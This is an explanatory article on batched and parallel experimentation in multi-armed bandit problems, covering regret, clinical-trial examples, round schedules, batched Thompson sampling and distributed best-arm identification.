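# Batched experiments, delayed feedback and the limits of parallel exploration

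## What is lost when experiments run in parallel instead of in sequence?

Parallel exploration means running many experiments at the same time to find out which of several options works best. Drug developers do this when they treat a whole group of patients before looking at any outcomes, as do chemists who screen compounds by the plate and engineers who train dozens of versions of a machine learning model at once. It saves calendar time, but someone who starts a hundred experiments together has to choose them all without knowing how any turned out, and will probably use some on options that an earlier result would have ruled out. Statisticians and computer scientists have quantified this loss of information mostly in one simple model, the multi-armed bandit.

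### Arms, gaps and regret

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average. The learner does not know these averages, and after each choice it sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", but Thompson introduced the problem with clinical trials in mind (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, 2023), and Robbins later gave it its modern form.

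An arm's gap, written Δ, is the difference between the best arm's average reward and its own. Regret is the total reward lost compared with choosing the best arm every time. Each trial of an inferior arm costs that arm's gap, so the expected regret over T experiments is

R(T) = Δ₁n₁ + Δ₂n₂ + … + Δ_K n_K

where nᵢ is the number of times the learner expects to try arm i.

Regret is the right measure for someone who earns or loses while learning, such as a doctor whose patients are also the subjects of the study. A chemist screening compounds cares only about the quality of the final pick, because testing a poor compound harms nobody. This aim is called best-arm identification, and it conflicts with keeping regret low, because a low-regret learner soon stops trying the arms that look worse and so collects little evidence that they really are worse. Slivkins (2019) shows in *Introduction to Multi-Armed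 Bandits* that, on a fixed problem with enough trials, alternating the arms makes the expected shortfall of the final pick fall almost exponentially in the number of trials, T, whereas his upper bound on the shortfall for a standard low-regret method falls only as a power of T.

In trials of realistic size, assigning more patients to the better treatment can greatly reduce statistical power. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* reports simulations of a two-arm trial with 116 patients, in which the new treatment really was better. An equal random split put 50% of patients on the better treatment and detected the difference in 90% of simulated trials, which is a power of 90%. Of two bandit methods explained below, Thompson sampling put 73% of patients on the better treatment and had 87% power, while an upper-confidence-bound rule put 87% on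 it but had only 56% power. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, recalls finding it unethical that trialists kept randomly assigning patients to therapies that were already doing poorly, and that they avoided the dilemma by not looking at the outcomes. The simulations support one defence of the trialists' approach, which is that equal randomisation can make a trial more likely to detect a real difference.

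### A trial with 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients need treatment and two treatments are available. One succeeds 50% of the time and the other 60%, but nobody knows which is which. Giving everyone the better treatment would produce 600 successes on average.

If the doctors split the patients evenly and treat them all at once, 500 people get the worse treatment. Each of them has a 0.1 lower chance of success, so the regret is 50 successes on average.

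Now suppose the doctors give each treatment to 100 patients, wait for the outcomes, and give the other 800 whichever treatment did better. The test loses 10 expected successes. The difference between the two observed success rates averages 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7, so the worse treatment comes out ahead about 7.7% of the time. Choosing it would lose 80 successes over the remaining 800 patients, which adds about 6 to the expected loss, for a total of about 16. Checking the data once, a fifth of the way through, therefore removes two thirds of the loss from never checking.

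The size of the test matters, but it doesn't have to be exact. A test with 50 patients on each treatment would lose about 19 successes in total, and one with 150 on each would lose about 18. The right size depends on the gap between the treatments' success rates, which the doctors don't know. If the better treatment succeeded 80% of the time, a test with 100 patients on each would lose 30 successes, while 20 on each would keep the expected loss to about 11. If it succeeded 52% of the time, the test with 100 on each would pick the wrong treatment in 39% of cases and save hardly anything over the even split. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* deals with this by averaging over prior beliefs about the treatments. The planner adds up the expected gain for patients inside the trial and for those treated afterwards, and picks the test sizes that make the sum largest.

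### Experiments, rounds and wall-clock time

The two plans use the same number of experiments, T = 1,000, but differ in the number of rounds. A round is one cycle of choosing experiments, running them together and reading the results, and a batch is the set of experiments in one round. (Much of the bandit literature uses "round" for a single trial, which is equivalent only when trials run one at a time.) The even split takes one round and the test-then-treat plan takes two. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) points out that clinical trials generally run in batches because doctors cannot practically wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next. Within a batch, the choice of treatment can depend only on the results of earlier batches. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses M for the number of batches. M ranges from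 1, where the learner chooses every experiment before seeing any results, to T, where it can use each result before choosing the next experiment. Adaptivity is this freedom to use earlier results to choose later experiments.

Wall-clock time is the number of rounds multiplied by the latency, the time one experiment takes from start to result. If each patient's outcome takes six months to appear, the even split takes six months and the two-round plan takes a year. Treating the patients one at a time, and learning from each, would take 500 years, which is impractical however few successes it loses.

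Parallel experiments need not all start and finish together. A laboratory that starts an experiment every morning and waits ten days for each result has about ten in flight, meaning started but not yet reported. Its delay, the number of further experiments it starts before a given result arrives, is also about ten. Counting delay in experiments rather than days is useful because the learner does worse the more choices it makes without the missing result.

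Width and serial depth also limit how much time parallel experiments can save. Width is the number of experiments that can run at the same time. Serial depth is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step needs the result of the previous one. If each result takes a week and the width is 50, a thousand experiments take at least 20 weeks. If they include a chain of 30 such steps, they take at least 30 weeks, and buying more equipment does not reduce that minimum.

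### What a fully sequential learner achieves

Measuring what is lost when experiments run in parallel requires knowing how well a learner can do when it sees every result before making its next choice. Theorists use two benchmarks for this, and both describe how regret grows with T.

The worst-case benchmark is regret of order √(KT). Slivkins states that for any algorithm, there is a K-armed problem on which its regret is at least a constant times √(KT). In these hard problems, the gaps between arms are about √(K/T). Telling two arms apart takes a number of trials proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between them, so gaps of this size are just too small to detect in T trials but still large enough for the losses to add up.

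When the gaps stay fixed and T grows, regret can be far smaller, of order log T. The learner then tries each inferior arm with gap Δ about log(T)/Δ² times, which adds about log(T)/Δ to the regret. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no consistently good method can beat this rate in the long run, and they proposed a rule that attains it. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) recounts this history.

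Two families of methods come close to these benchmarks. An upper-confidence-bound rule gives each arm a score equal to its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the arm gets more trials, and picks the arm with the highest score. An arm gets another trial because it has done well or because the learner still knows little about it. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. The chance of picking an arm therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best.

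A learner that fixes its exploration in advance has higher regret than one that adapts after each trial. Suppose it tries each arm N times, then commits to one arm for the rest of T trials. The test adds up to N to its regret, and the error left in its estimates can add about 1/√N on every later trial, or about T/√N in total. Balancing the two gives N of about T^(2/3), and regret of the same order. For two arms and a million trials, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the sequential benchmark.

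Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out the exact constants for two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. As T grows, the regret of the best strategy in each class approaches a multiple of log(T)/Δ:

| Strategy | Gap known | Gap unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test of fixed size, then commit | 4 | no workable test size |
| Test until the answer is clear, then commit | 1 | 4 |
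| Fully sequential | 1/2 | 2 |

When the gap is known, being able to decide during the test when to stop reduces regret by a factor of four. Being able to return to the other arm later reduces it by another factor of two, because the arm that looked better in the test may do worse afterwards, and a learner that has committed cannot switch. The gap is usually unknown, and in that case a test of fixed size cannot achieve logarithmic regret.

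These constants describe very long horizons and should not be read as forecasts for a trial of ordinary size. Adjusted for the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, the factor of 4 in the top row predicts a loss of about 68 successes in the 1,000-patient example, where the direct calculation gave 16. Garivier and colleagues warn that the regret of their own fixed-size test falls below the asymptotic formula by a margin that grows without limit. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, also finds that on data from real sources such as movie ratings, asymptotically optimal algorithms had less regret than the Lai–Robbins limit at every horizon he tested. So although the log T benchmark is a sound guide to how regret grows, it is a poor estimate of how much regret a study with a few thousand experiments has to accept.

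### Amdahl's law, and why learning loses more

Computer engineers faced a version of this question in the 1960s, when they asked how much faster a machine with many processors could be than a machine with one. Amdahl (1967) argued that the gain would be limited because managing data accounted for about 40% of executed instructions and seemed to be sequential by nature. He thought designers might halve this work but probably could not cut it to a third, so it alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate.

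His paper has no equations, but later writers put the argument into a formula. Speed-up is sequential wall-clock time divided by parallel wall-clock time for the same quality of result. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and P workers divide the rest among them, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

With s = 0.1 and P = 1,000 the speed-up is 9.9. A million workers would not bring it above 10.

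Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem on it, and that mostly the parallel part grows. On a machine with 1,024 processors, his group at Sandia National Laboratories measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, where Amdahl's formula for a problem of fixed size would have allowed roughly 110 to 200. The objection carries over to experiments, since a laboratory that doubles its equipment usually tests more things. But Gustafson's speed-up measures how much more work can be done in a given time. Amdahl's formula still applies to how much sooner a given answer will arrive, because the size of that problem is fixed.

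Even that formula overstates the benefit of running experiments in parallel when the goal is to learn. It treats the parallel part as a fixed list of tasks that are equally useful in any order, but which experiments are worth running depends on how the others came out. The 1,000 patients treated all at once are an example. Their treatments involve no serial work, so s is zero and the formula gives a speed-up of 1,000 over treating them one at a time. The plan does finish sooner, but it loses 50 successes, and even a single pause would have cut that loss to 16.

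To get the same quality in fewer rounds, the learner has to run more experiments, including some that a sequential experimenter would have skipped. Experimenters can often make this trade, whereas a computer program largely fixes how many of its steps must run in sequence. The simplest task is deciding which of two arms is better when the size of the gap between them is known. For this task, Garivier and colleagues take the number of extra experiments from Wald's 1945 work on sequential testing. When the tolerated chance of error is small, a single batch needs about four times as many comparisons as a sequential test needs on average. If the sequential test would take N comparisons, running about 4N at once reduces the number of rounds from N to one.

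## How many rounds of experiments match fully sequential learning?

In the trial with 1,000 patients, looking at the outcomes once removed two thirds of the loss from never looking. Further looks also help, but in an ordinary bandit problem the added benefit soon becomes negligible. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner with a million experiments needs five rounds to come within 25% of the worst-case regret of fully sequential learning, and a learner with a trillion needs six. Adding more arms raises the regret but not the number of rounds needed.

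The first result of this kind came from Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), who were studying a different problem, in which learners are penalized whenever they switch arms. Their algorithm switches so rarely that it can run in about log log T batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) reports that its regret is at most of order √(KT log K), close to the sequential benchmark of √(KT). Perchet and colleagues then worked out the best achievable regret for each number of rounds with two arms, and Gao and colleagues extended the result to any number of arms.

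### Batched successive elimination

Gao and colleagues call their method batched successive elimination. Before starting, the learner fixes the number of rounds, M, and the points at which it will read the results: after t₁ experiments in total, then after t₂, and so on up to t_M = T. All K arms start out active. In every round but the last, the learner divides the experiments equally among the active arms. At the end of the round it works out each arm's average reward so far, and drops any arm whose average is below the highest one by at least

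√(γ log(TK) / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried each active arm, and γ is a constant that sets how cautious it is. In the last round it puts every experiment on the active arm with the highest average. Exploring at that stage would be pointless, as Perchet and colleagues note, because no later round could use the information.

Suppose a learner has ten arms, a million experiments and three rounds, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. On Gao and colleagues' schedule, which the next part derives, the first round has 2,683 experiments, or 268 per arm. With γ set to 1, as in their simulations, the learner then drops any arm whose average is at least 0.25 below the leader's. If four arms survive, each gets about 34,000 more trials in the second round, and the margin shrinks to 0.02. In the third round, the learner uses the remaining 861,000 experiments on whichever arm is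 then ahead.

The method uses few pulls on poor arms because they fail the first, crude test, and it runs the long comparison only on arms that are hard to tell apart. The proof needs a γ of at least 12, which makes every margin about 3.5 times as wide. With that setting, the chance of ever dropping the best arm is at most 1/(TK).

### When to read the results

The method works with any schedule, but its regret depends heavily on when the learner reads the results. Working out how much regret each round can add gives the best schedule, and the same argument shows that no other method can do much better.

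Suppose there are two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. One arm is better by Δ, and it is equally likely to be either. During round m, the learner can use only the t_(m−1) results from earlier rounds. Perchet and colleagues apply a standard inequality from hypothesis testing to show that, whatever its method, each of its choices in that round is wrong with probability at least

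¼ exp(−t_(m−1) Δ² / 2).

If Δ equals 1/√t_(m−1), this probability is 0.15. A gap of that size is too small to detect before the round starts, so the learner makes the wrong choice in a substantial share of the round, and each wrong choice costs Δ. When the round is much longer than everything before it, the damage is of order t_m/√t_(m−1). In the first round the learner has no results at all, so half its choices are wrong on average, and a gap of 1 costs about t₁/2. The worst-case regret is therefore at least a constant times the largest of these M quantities:

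t₁, t₂/√t₁, t₃/√t₂, …, T/√t_(M−1)

Reading results earlier reduces the regret in one round but increases it in the next. With two rounds and a million experiments, reading the results after 1,000 experiments gives a regret of 1,000 in the first round and 31,600 in the second. Reading them after 100,000 gives 100,000 and 3,200. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when the results are read after 10,000 experiments, which gives 10,000 in each round.

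In general, the best schedule makes all M quantities equal to some common value a. That means t₁ = a and t_m = a√t_(m−1), so the reading times are a, a^(3/2), a^(7/4) and so on, up to a^(2−2^(1−M)). The last of these has to equal T, which gives

a = T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))).

Gao and colleagues call this the minimax schedule. They prove that batched successive elimination on this schedule has regret of at most √K · T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method that fixes its reading times in advance can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors.

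With M rounds, the exponent of T in the regret is 1/2 + 1/(2(2^M − 1)), so regret exceeds the sequential rate of √T by a factor of T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))). Each additional round roughly halves the exponent of this factor. The factor becomes a constant once 2^M is about as large as log T, which takes about log log T rounds.

The other sequential benchmark, for fixed gaps, is regret of order log(T)/Δ for each inferior arm. The goal is now to keep regret to a small multiple of 1/Δ for any Δ, so the regret from round m is multiplied by Δ, which gives t_m/t_(m−1). An arm with gap Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials to rule out. If the learner reads its results just before reaching that number, it has to wait for the next reading, and by then it has run too many trials by a factor of about the ratio of the two reading times. The best schedule keeps this ratio constant at T^(1/M). This geometric schedule gives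 regret of order K · T^(1/M)/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest gap, and the lower bound again matches up to logarithmic factors.

With M = log T rounds, T^(1/M) equals e, about 2.7, so about log T rounds are enough to match the fixed-gap benchmark. Gao and colleagues show that at least log T/log log T rounds are necessary. This number is smaller because their lower bound holds only up to logarithmic factors, and T^(1/M) is already down to log T when M = log T/log log T.

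### A million experiments in a few rounds

The table shows the values of these formulas for T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on K. The reading times and the last round's share are for the minimax schedule, and the final column is for the geometric schedule.

| Rounds | Worst-case factor | Results read after | Share in last round | Fixed-gap factor, T^(1/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
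| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000; 1,000,000 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,683 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 | 86% | 100 |
| 4 | 1,585 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 | 60% | 32 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000; 1,000,000 | 36% | 16 |
| Fully sequential | 1,000 | every experiment | – | 1 |

A second round cuts the worst-case factor by 99% and a third cuts it by another 73%, but the fifth cuts it by only 21%. The fixed-gap factor falls more slowly, taking 14 rounds to reach 2.7. All these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Perchet and colleagues include a logarithm in their version of the calculation, which alone moves the first two readings of the three-round schedule to about 3,900 and 95,000 experiments.

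Which schedule is better depends on the gap between the arms. With three rounds, the geometric schedule has its readings after 100 and 10,000 experiments, much earlier than the minimax schedule. For two arms, with γ = 1 and a reward standard deviation of 1, the expected regret can be calculated directly. If the gap is 1, it is about 100 on the geometric schedule and 1,340 on the minimax schedule, where the worse arm is still tested until the first reading. If the gap is 0.02, it is about 3,300 on the geometric schedule and 1,400 on the minimax schedule, because the geometric schedule requires a final choice after 10,000 experiments and that choice is wrong about 16% of the time. It is therefore better to read the first results early if large differences between the options are expected, and to wait if a near-tie is the main concern.

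This choice explains an old disagreement about two-stage trials. Statisticians who followed Colton in averaging over prior beliefs usually advised a first stage of about √T patients, as the geometric schedule does for two rounds. Those who guarded against the worst case arrived at a regret of order T^(2/3), which calls for a first stage of about T^(2/3) patients. In the 1,000-patient trial, the first stage would have about 32 patients under the first approach and about 100 under the second. A first stage of 100 puts 50 patients on each treatment, which did nearly as well as the best size in the earlier example.

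Rounds of equal size do much worse than either schedule, although they are common in clinical trials with interim analyses. With five equal rounds, the first reading comes after 200,000 experiments, when a gap of 1 would already have caused a loss of 100,000. With the five-round minimax schedule, the loss by the first reading would be about 625.

Simulations support the claim that a handful of rounds is enough. Gao and colleagues tested their method with 50,000 experiments and three arms, one with an average reward of 0.6 and the others with 0.5. The minimax schedule usually had the lowest regret of the three kinds of schedule, and with four rounds it came close to an upper-confidence-bound rule that received each result immediately. Perchet and colleagues compared their own two-arm version with UCB2, an upper-confidence-bound rule that also works in batches but needs many more. With normally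 distributed rewards, a gap of 0.1 and between 10,000 and 40,000 experiments, the minimax schedule had lower regret with five rounds than UCB2 had with about 50. Over the full range of settings, UCB2 generally did better, except when the rewards had heavy tails. But in a trial that measures outcomes after six months, UCB2 could need as many as 56 rounds and take 28 years, while the minimax schedule would take 18 months.

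### Few rounds need great width

The last round holds most of the experiments in every plan with up to four rounds, and with five rounds the last two hold 74%. A plan with few rounds therefore requires running many experiments at once. If each experiment takes a day, the three-round plan finishes a million experiments in three days, but only if the learner can run 861,000 of them at once. A learner limited to 1,000 at a time would need 1,002 days for the same plan, and at least 1,000 days for any plan. It would also get new results every day, with no reason to wait for the end of a round to use them. For such a learner, the relevant question is how much late results hurt its performance, which is a separate calculation.

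In some applications, the capacity to run the last round in parallel already exists, because that round is ordinary use of the winning option. Perchet and colleagues describe medical practice as a pilot, a full trial and then use for all patients who may benefit. The third stage needs hospitals but no trial staff. Similarly, an advertiser who has settled on one advertisement shows it to everyone at once. The earlier rounds are harder to accommodate. In the three-round plan, the second round is about 50 times as large as the first, and a laboratory with a fixed number of benches cannot expand that fast. However, a laboratory that only wants to know which option is best can skip the last round, which contributes nothing to the choice.

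### Changing the size of rounds along the way

Choosing each round's size based on the results so far might reduce the number of rounds a learner needs. This requires at least three rounds, because the learner must set the first round's size before it has any data, and the last round takes whatever is left. Gao and colleagues show that, with M rounds, adapting the sizes can lower the best achievable regret by a factor of at most about M².

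Their proof fixes M reference times, spaced like the minimax schedule. Whatever round sizes the learner chooses, at least one round must start before one reference time and run past the next. For each such round, there is a gap too small to detect from the results available at its start, so the learner cannot tell from them that the round should be shorter. The proof loses one factor of M because the learner's behaviour is spread over M possible cases, the least likely of which may almost never happen. It loses the other because it has to shrink the gaps to make the cases hard to tell apart.

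This loss has a negligible effect on how regret grows with T, since M is at most about log T in the cases of interest, but it matters at realistic sizes. With three rounds and a million experiments, dividing 2,683 by 9 gives a bound of 298, which is below the regret of 1,000 that even a fully sequential learner cannot avoid. The bound therefore does not rule out a large benefit from adjusting the three rounds along the way. Ignoring constants, T would have to exceed 20 trillion before the three-round bound exceeded the sequential benchmark.

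Gao and colleagues left open whether a sharper argument could remove the M² factor. Two later lower bounds for more structured problems also lose a power of the number of batches. One is in *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026), where Ma, Chen and Scarlett find that adaptive batch sizes are essentially no better than fixed ones when the reward is a smooth function of the setting. The other is in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024), which covers rewards that depend on the circumstances of each trial.

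Adaptive batch sizes help when the gaps are unequal. The fixed-gap bound for batched successive elimination is proportional to K/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, as if every inferior arm were as hard to rule out as the closest rival. Esfandiari and colleagues instead fix how many times the learner tries each surviving arm in a round, so the round shrinks as arms drop out. Their bound replaces K/Δ with the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the inferior arms, where Δᵢ is the gap for arm i. Suppose one of 100 arms always gives a reward of 1, another averages 0.99, and the other 98 always give 0. K/Δ is then 10,000, while the sum is 198.

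The learner often does not choose when to read results. A trial's monitoring board, for example, may meet on irregular dates. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, Qiao and Wu (2026) measure the difficulty of a schedule by α, the largest ratio of a batch's size to the number of experiments before it. Their algorithm keeps worst-case regret to about √(αKT) on any schedule, up to logarithmic factors. In the fixed-gap case, its regret is at most about α² times the sequential rate, and they construct a problem on which every algorithm's regret is at least α^(3/2) times that rate.

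This suggests keeping each round no larger than all the earlier rounds combined. Such a round loses little compared with fully sequential learning, because each choice in it uses at least half the data that a sequential experimenter would have. Under this rule, a schedule that starts with a single experiment can at most double its total each round, so it takes about 20 rounds to reach a million. Schedules with few rounds break the rule and can still do well, so α is a coarse measure for them. The three-round minimax schedule has an α of 2,683 because its first round follows no data. The general bound for it is therefore about 52,000√K, while the schedule's own analysis gives 2,683√K.

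### Thompson sampling in batches

Elimination gives every surviving arm the same number of trials, even when one is clearly ahead. Thompson sampling gives more trials to the arms that look better. It also adapts easily to batches, because the learner can keep drawing from the same probability distributions during a batch and update them only at the end.

*Batched Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karpov and Zhang, 2021) combines this idea with the two schedules above. At the start of each round, the learner calculates each arm's probability of being the best and divides the round's experiments in proportion. It drops any arm whose probability is less than a hundredth of the leader's. For two arms, Karpov and Zhang prove that the regret matches that of elimination for every number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. They have no such proof for more arms, and they consider their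 empirical results the main contribution. They report that the method beat earlier batched algorithms, and that the version for fixed gaps even beat fully sequential Thompson sampling on many data sets. That advantage may come from dropping arms and dividing trials by a fixed rule, which the sequential version does not do, rather than from waiting for results.

The minimax and geometric schedules both require knowing T in advance. Researchers running a trial may not know how many patients will eventually need treatment, and a website's operators do not know how many visitors it will have. The usual remedy is to guess T and restart with a larger guess whenever the number of experiments exceeds it. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, point out that this works for the fixed-gap benchmark but not for the worst-case one. Depending on how fast the guesses grow, either regret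 rises well above √T or the number of rounds rises to order log T.

Their algorithm needs no guess. It divides the experiments into cycles, and each cycle ends when the learner first picks a different arm from the one it started with. A batch ends when the number of cycles involving some arm has grown by a set factor, such as two, since the batch began. As the learner becomes more confident, it picks the same arm many times in a row, so cycles get longer and each batch contains more of them. This single policy comes close to both sequential benchmarks, with regret of order log(T)/Δ per inferior arm when gaps are fixed and √(KT log T) at worst.

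The drawback is that the method can take more rounds. The guaranteed maximum is of order K log T, so unlike elimination, the method may need more rounds when there are more arms. For ten arms, a million experiments and a growth factor of two, the limit is 177 rounds. On any fixed problem, however, the expected number is only of order K log log T. This is consistent with the lower bound of log T/log log T rounds for the fixed-gap benchmark, because that bound covers all gaps at once, including ones that shrink as T grows. If the gap stays fixed as T grows, the learner becomes confident after a number of experiments proportional to log T, and nearly all the rest fall into a few very long batches.

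Using the data to choose when a batch ends matters for this kind of result. *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that ordinary Thompson sampling keeps its logarithmic regret under any schedule in which the number of batches grows faster than log T. That condition excludes the geometric schedule with log T batches, and the proof for so few batches relies on adaptive batch sizes.

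### Few rounds and little memory

All these methods carry a count and an average for every arm from one round to the next. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that can keep only W bits between rounds. A fully sequential learner can get close to the √(KT) benchmark with memory of order log T bits, enough for a few numbers, because it can reuse the same space for one arm after another. A learner with plenty of memory needs only about log log T rounds to get that close. When memory and rounds are both limited, the learner needs at least order K/W rounds once T is large enough.

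The proof counts the information that passes between rounds. Suppose half of the K arms give an average reward of 0.5 and the other half give none, and the learner does not know which are which. It cannot settle on the first good arm it finds, because any other good arm might be better by about √(K/T), and detecting that difference takes about T/K trials of that arm. To keep regret low in every case, the learner has to give each good arm a reasonable chance of getting that many trials while rarely trying the bad ones. A record of which arms it tried often therefore contains information about the good arms proportional to K bits. But its choices within a round depend only on what it remembered at the start, which is at most W bits. Over B rounds that is at most BW bits, so BW must be at least proportional to K.

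Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly reaches this limit. It stores the best arm found so far and compares it with a small block of other arms over several rounds, then discards their statistics and moves on to the next block. Doubling the memory doubles the size of the block and halves the number of rounds.

Most experimenters are far from this limit. Storing a count and an average for each of 10,000 arms, at 20 bits per number, takes about 50 kilobytes. A learner with only 40 bits, enough for one arm's statistics, would need on the order of 250 rounds for the same arms. Huang and colleagues have in mind online advertising and recommendation systems, where the number of arms can be very large and keeping statistics for each in fast memory can be expensive.

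## How much faster do parallel experimenters find the best option?

In best-arm identification, the only harm from poor trials is the time they take, so the aim is to identify the best arm as quickly as possible with an acceptably small chance of error. A hundred experimenters who compare results once, at the end, can finish about ten times faster than one working alone. If they compare results several times, they can finish nearly a hundred times faster. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

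In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013), Hillel, Koren and colleagues proposed a model in which k players work on the same K arms. They had clusters of computers in mind. In each time step, every player tries one arm and sees the reward at once. At certain points the players hold an exchange, where each broadcasts a message to all the others. Between exchanges, a player can adapt only to its own results. This is still more than a learner can do during a batch, when it cannot adapt to any results. Since each player runs one experiment per time step, the speed-up is the number of experiments a lone player would need divided by the number each team member runs.

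Ruling out inferior arm i takes about 1/Δᵢ² experiments, so a single player needs about H experiments in total, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the inferior arms.

### One exchange at the end

The obvious ways to divide the work don't help. If every player tackles the whole problem and the team takes a majority vote, the team takes as long as one player working alone, because each player still has to be likely to find the right answer. Giving each player a separate share of the arms can also fail, because the best and second-best arms may go to the same player, who then needs nearly as many experiments as a lone player would for all the arms.

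In Hillel and colleagues' method, each of the k players draws a random set of the K arms, with a size proportional to K/√k, so the players' sets overlap. Each player spends half its time looking for the best arm in its set and the other half retesting the arm it picked, then reports that arm and its average reward in the retest. The team pools the reported averages for each arm that more than √k players picked and chooses the arm with the highest pooled average.

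Suppose there are 10,000 arms. One succeeds 51% of the time, another succeeds 50% of the time, and the rest never succeed. Ignoring constants, a single player needs 10,000 experiments to find the two good arms and another 10,000 to tell them apart, because their success rates differ by 0.01. Now suppose 100 players each search a random tenth of the arms, using 1,000 experiments to search and 1,000 to retest the arm they pick. About ten players have the best arm in their share, so together they retest it about 10,000 times, and about ten others retest the second-best arm as often. Each player runs 2,000 experiments instead of 20,000, so the speed-up is 10, the square root of the number of players.

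Smaller shares would be quicker to search but would produce too little evidence. If each player took a hundredth of the arms, only about one player would have the best arm, and that player would retest it just 100 times. In general, if each share is a fraction f of the arms, about fk players retest the best arm, and each has time for about fH trials, which makes about f²kH trials in total. In the hardest problems the final comparison takes about H trials, so f cannot be much smaller than 1/√k, and the speed-up, 1/f, cannot be much larger than √k.

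Hillel and colleagues prove that no other method with a single exchange at the end can do much better in general. In their argument, which uses the same kind of problem, a player who makes b experiments has at most about a b/10,000 chance of trying the best of the 10,000 arms, and can try it at most b times. On average, 100 players together therefore try it at most about b²/100 times, so b must be at least about 1,000 for them to reach 10,000 trials.

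The team saves time by doing more work. Its 100 players make 200,000 experiments between them, ten times as many as a lone player.

The speed-up of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the published method, each player's share contains 6K/√k arms, or 60% of all arms when there are 100 players. The number of experiments per player that guarantees success is 24/√k times the number for a lone player. With 100 players, that is 2.4 times as many, so the proof shows a benefit only for teams of more than 576. Hillel and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants, and a well-tuned version would probably help much smaller teams.

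### More exchanges

With more exchanges, the whole team can concentrate on the arms still in contention. In Hillel and colleagues' second method, the players divide the trials of each surviving arm equally. After the first exchange they drop arms whose pooled average is more than 1/2 below the highest, and they halve that threshold at each later exchange. The speed-up is of order k, and the method needs at most about 1 + log₂(1/Δ) exchanges, where Δ is the smallest gap. For a gap of 0.01, that is about eight. Sharing every result immediately would improve the speed-up by at most logarithmic factors.

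They also gave a version that works with any fixed number of exchanges, but it is weak when there are few. With 100 players and a target accuracy of 0.01, four exchanges give a speed-up of only about 10, which the voting method achieves with one. They did not know whether a second exchange could improve on a speed-up of √k.

Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, showed that it could. They count rounds as the periods between exchanges, so R rounds means R − 1 exchanges. Up to logarithmic factors, their method achieves

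speed-up = k^((R−1)/R) = k / k^(1/R).

The team falls short of a full k-fold speed-up by a factor of k^(1/R), and each additional round shrinks this factor.

| Rounds | Exchanges | Speed-up, 100 players | Speed-up, 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 22 | 464 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 1,585 |
| 10 | 9 | 63 | 3,981 |

The method first divides the arms among the players at random, and each player finds the best arm in its share. This leaves at most k candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 players and three stages, and each player can make about H/100 experiments per stage. In the first stage, each candidate gets one player and H/100 trials, enough to rule out every arm for which 1/Δᵢ² is below H/100. Since the 1/Δᵢ² terms add up to H, at most 100 arms survive. Each survivor then gets ten players and H/10 trials, which leaves at most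 ten arms. In the last stage, each arm gets 100 players and H trials, enough to find the best. Each player has made about H/100 experiments, ignoring the factor of three for the stages, so the speed-up is 100, or 1,000^(2/3). This version takes three exchanges, and Tao and colleagues use a further trick to save one.

When R is about ln k, k^(1/R) is about 2.7, so a team of 100 needs around five rounds to come within a constant factor of the full speed-up. But logarithmic factors make the proven speed-up smaller than the formula gives, by up to the fourth power of a logarithm. For 100 players, 100 arms and a problem that takes a lone player 100,000 experiments, that factor is about 184,000. The table therefore shows how the speed-up grows with the number of rounds, but not how large it would be for a team of 100.

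Tao and colleagues also prove that a team cannot do without these rounds. If the players have a fixed amount of time and want the lowest chance of error, a speed-up of β requires at least a constant times

ln k / (ln ln k + ln(k/β))

rounds. The bound covers values of β close to k, on problems that may take a lone player k² experiments or more. A team that accepts a larger shortfall, k/β, needs fewer rounds. For a speed-up within logarithmic factors of k, the requirement is of order ln k / ln ln k, slightly below the ln k rounds that their method uses.

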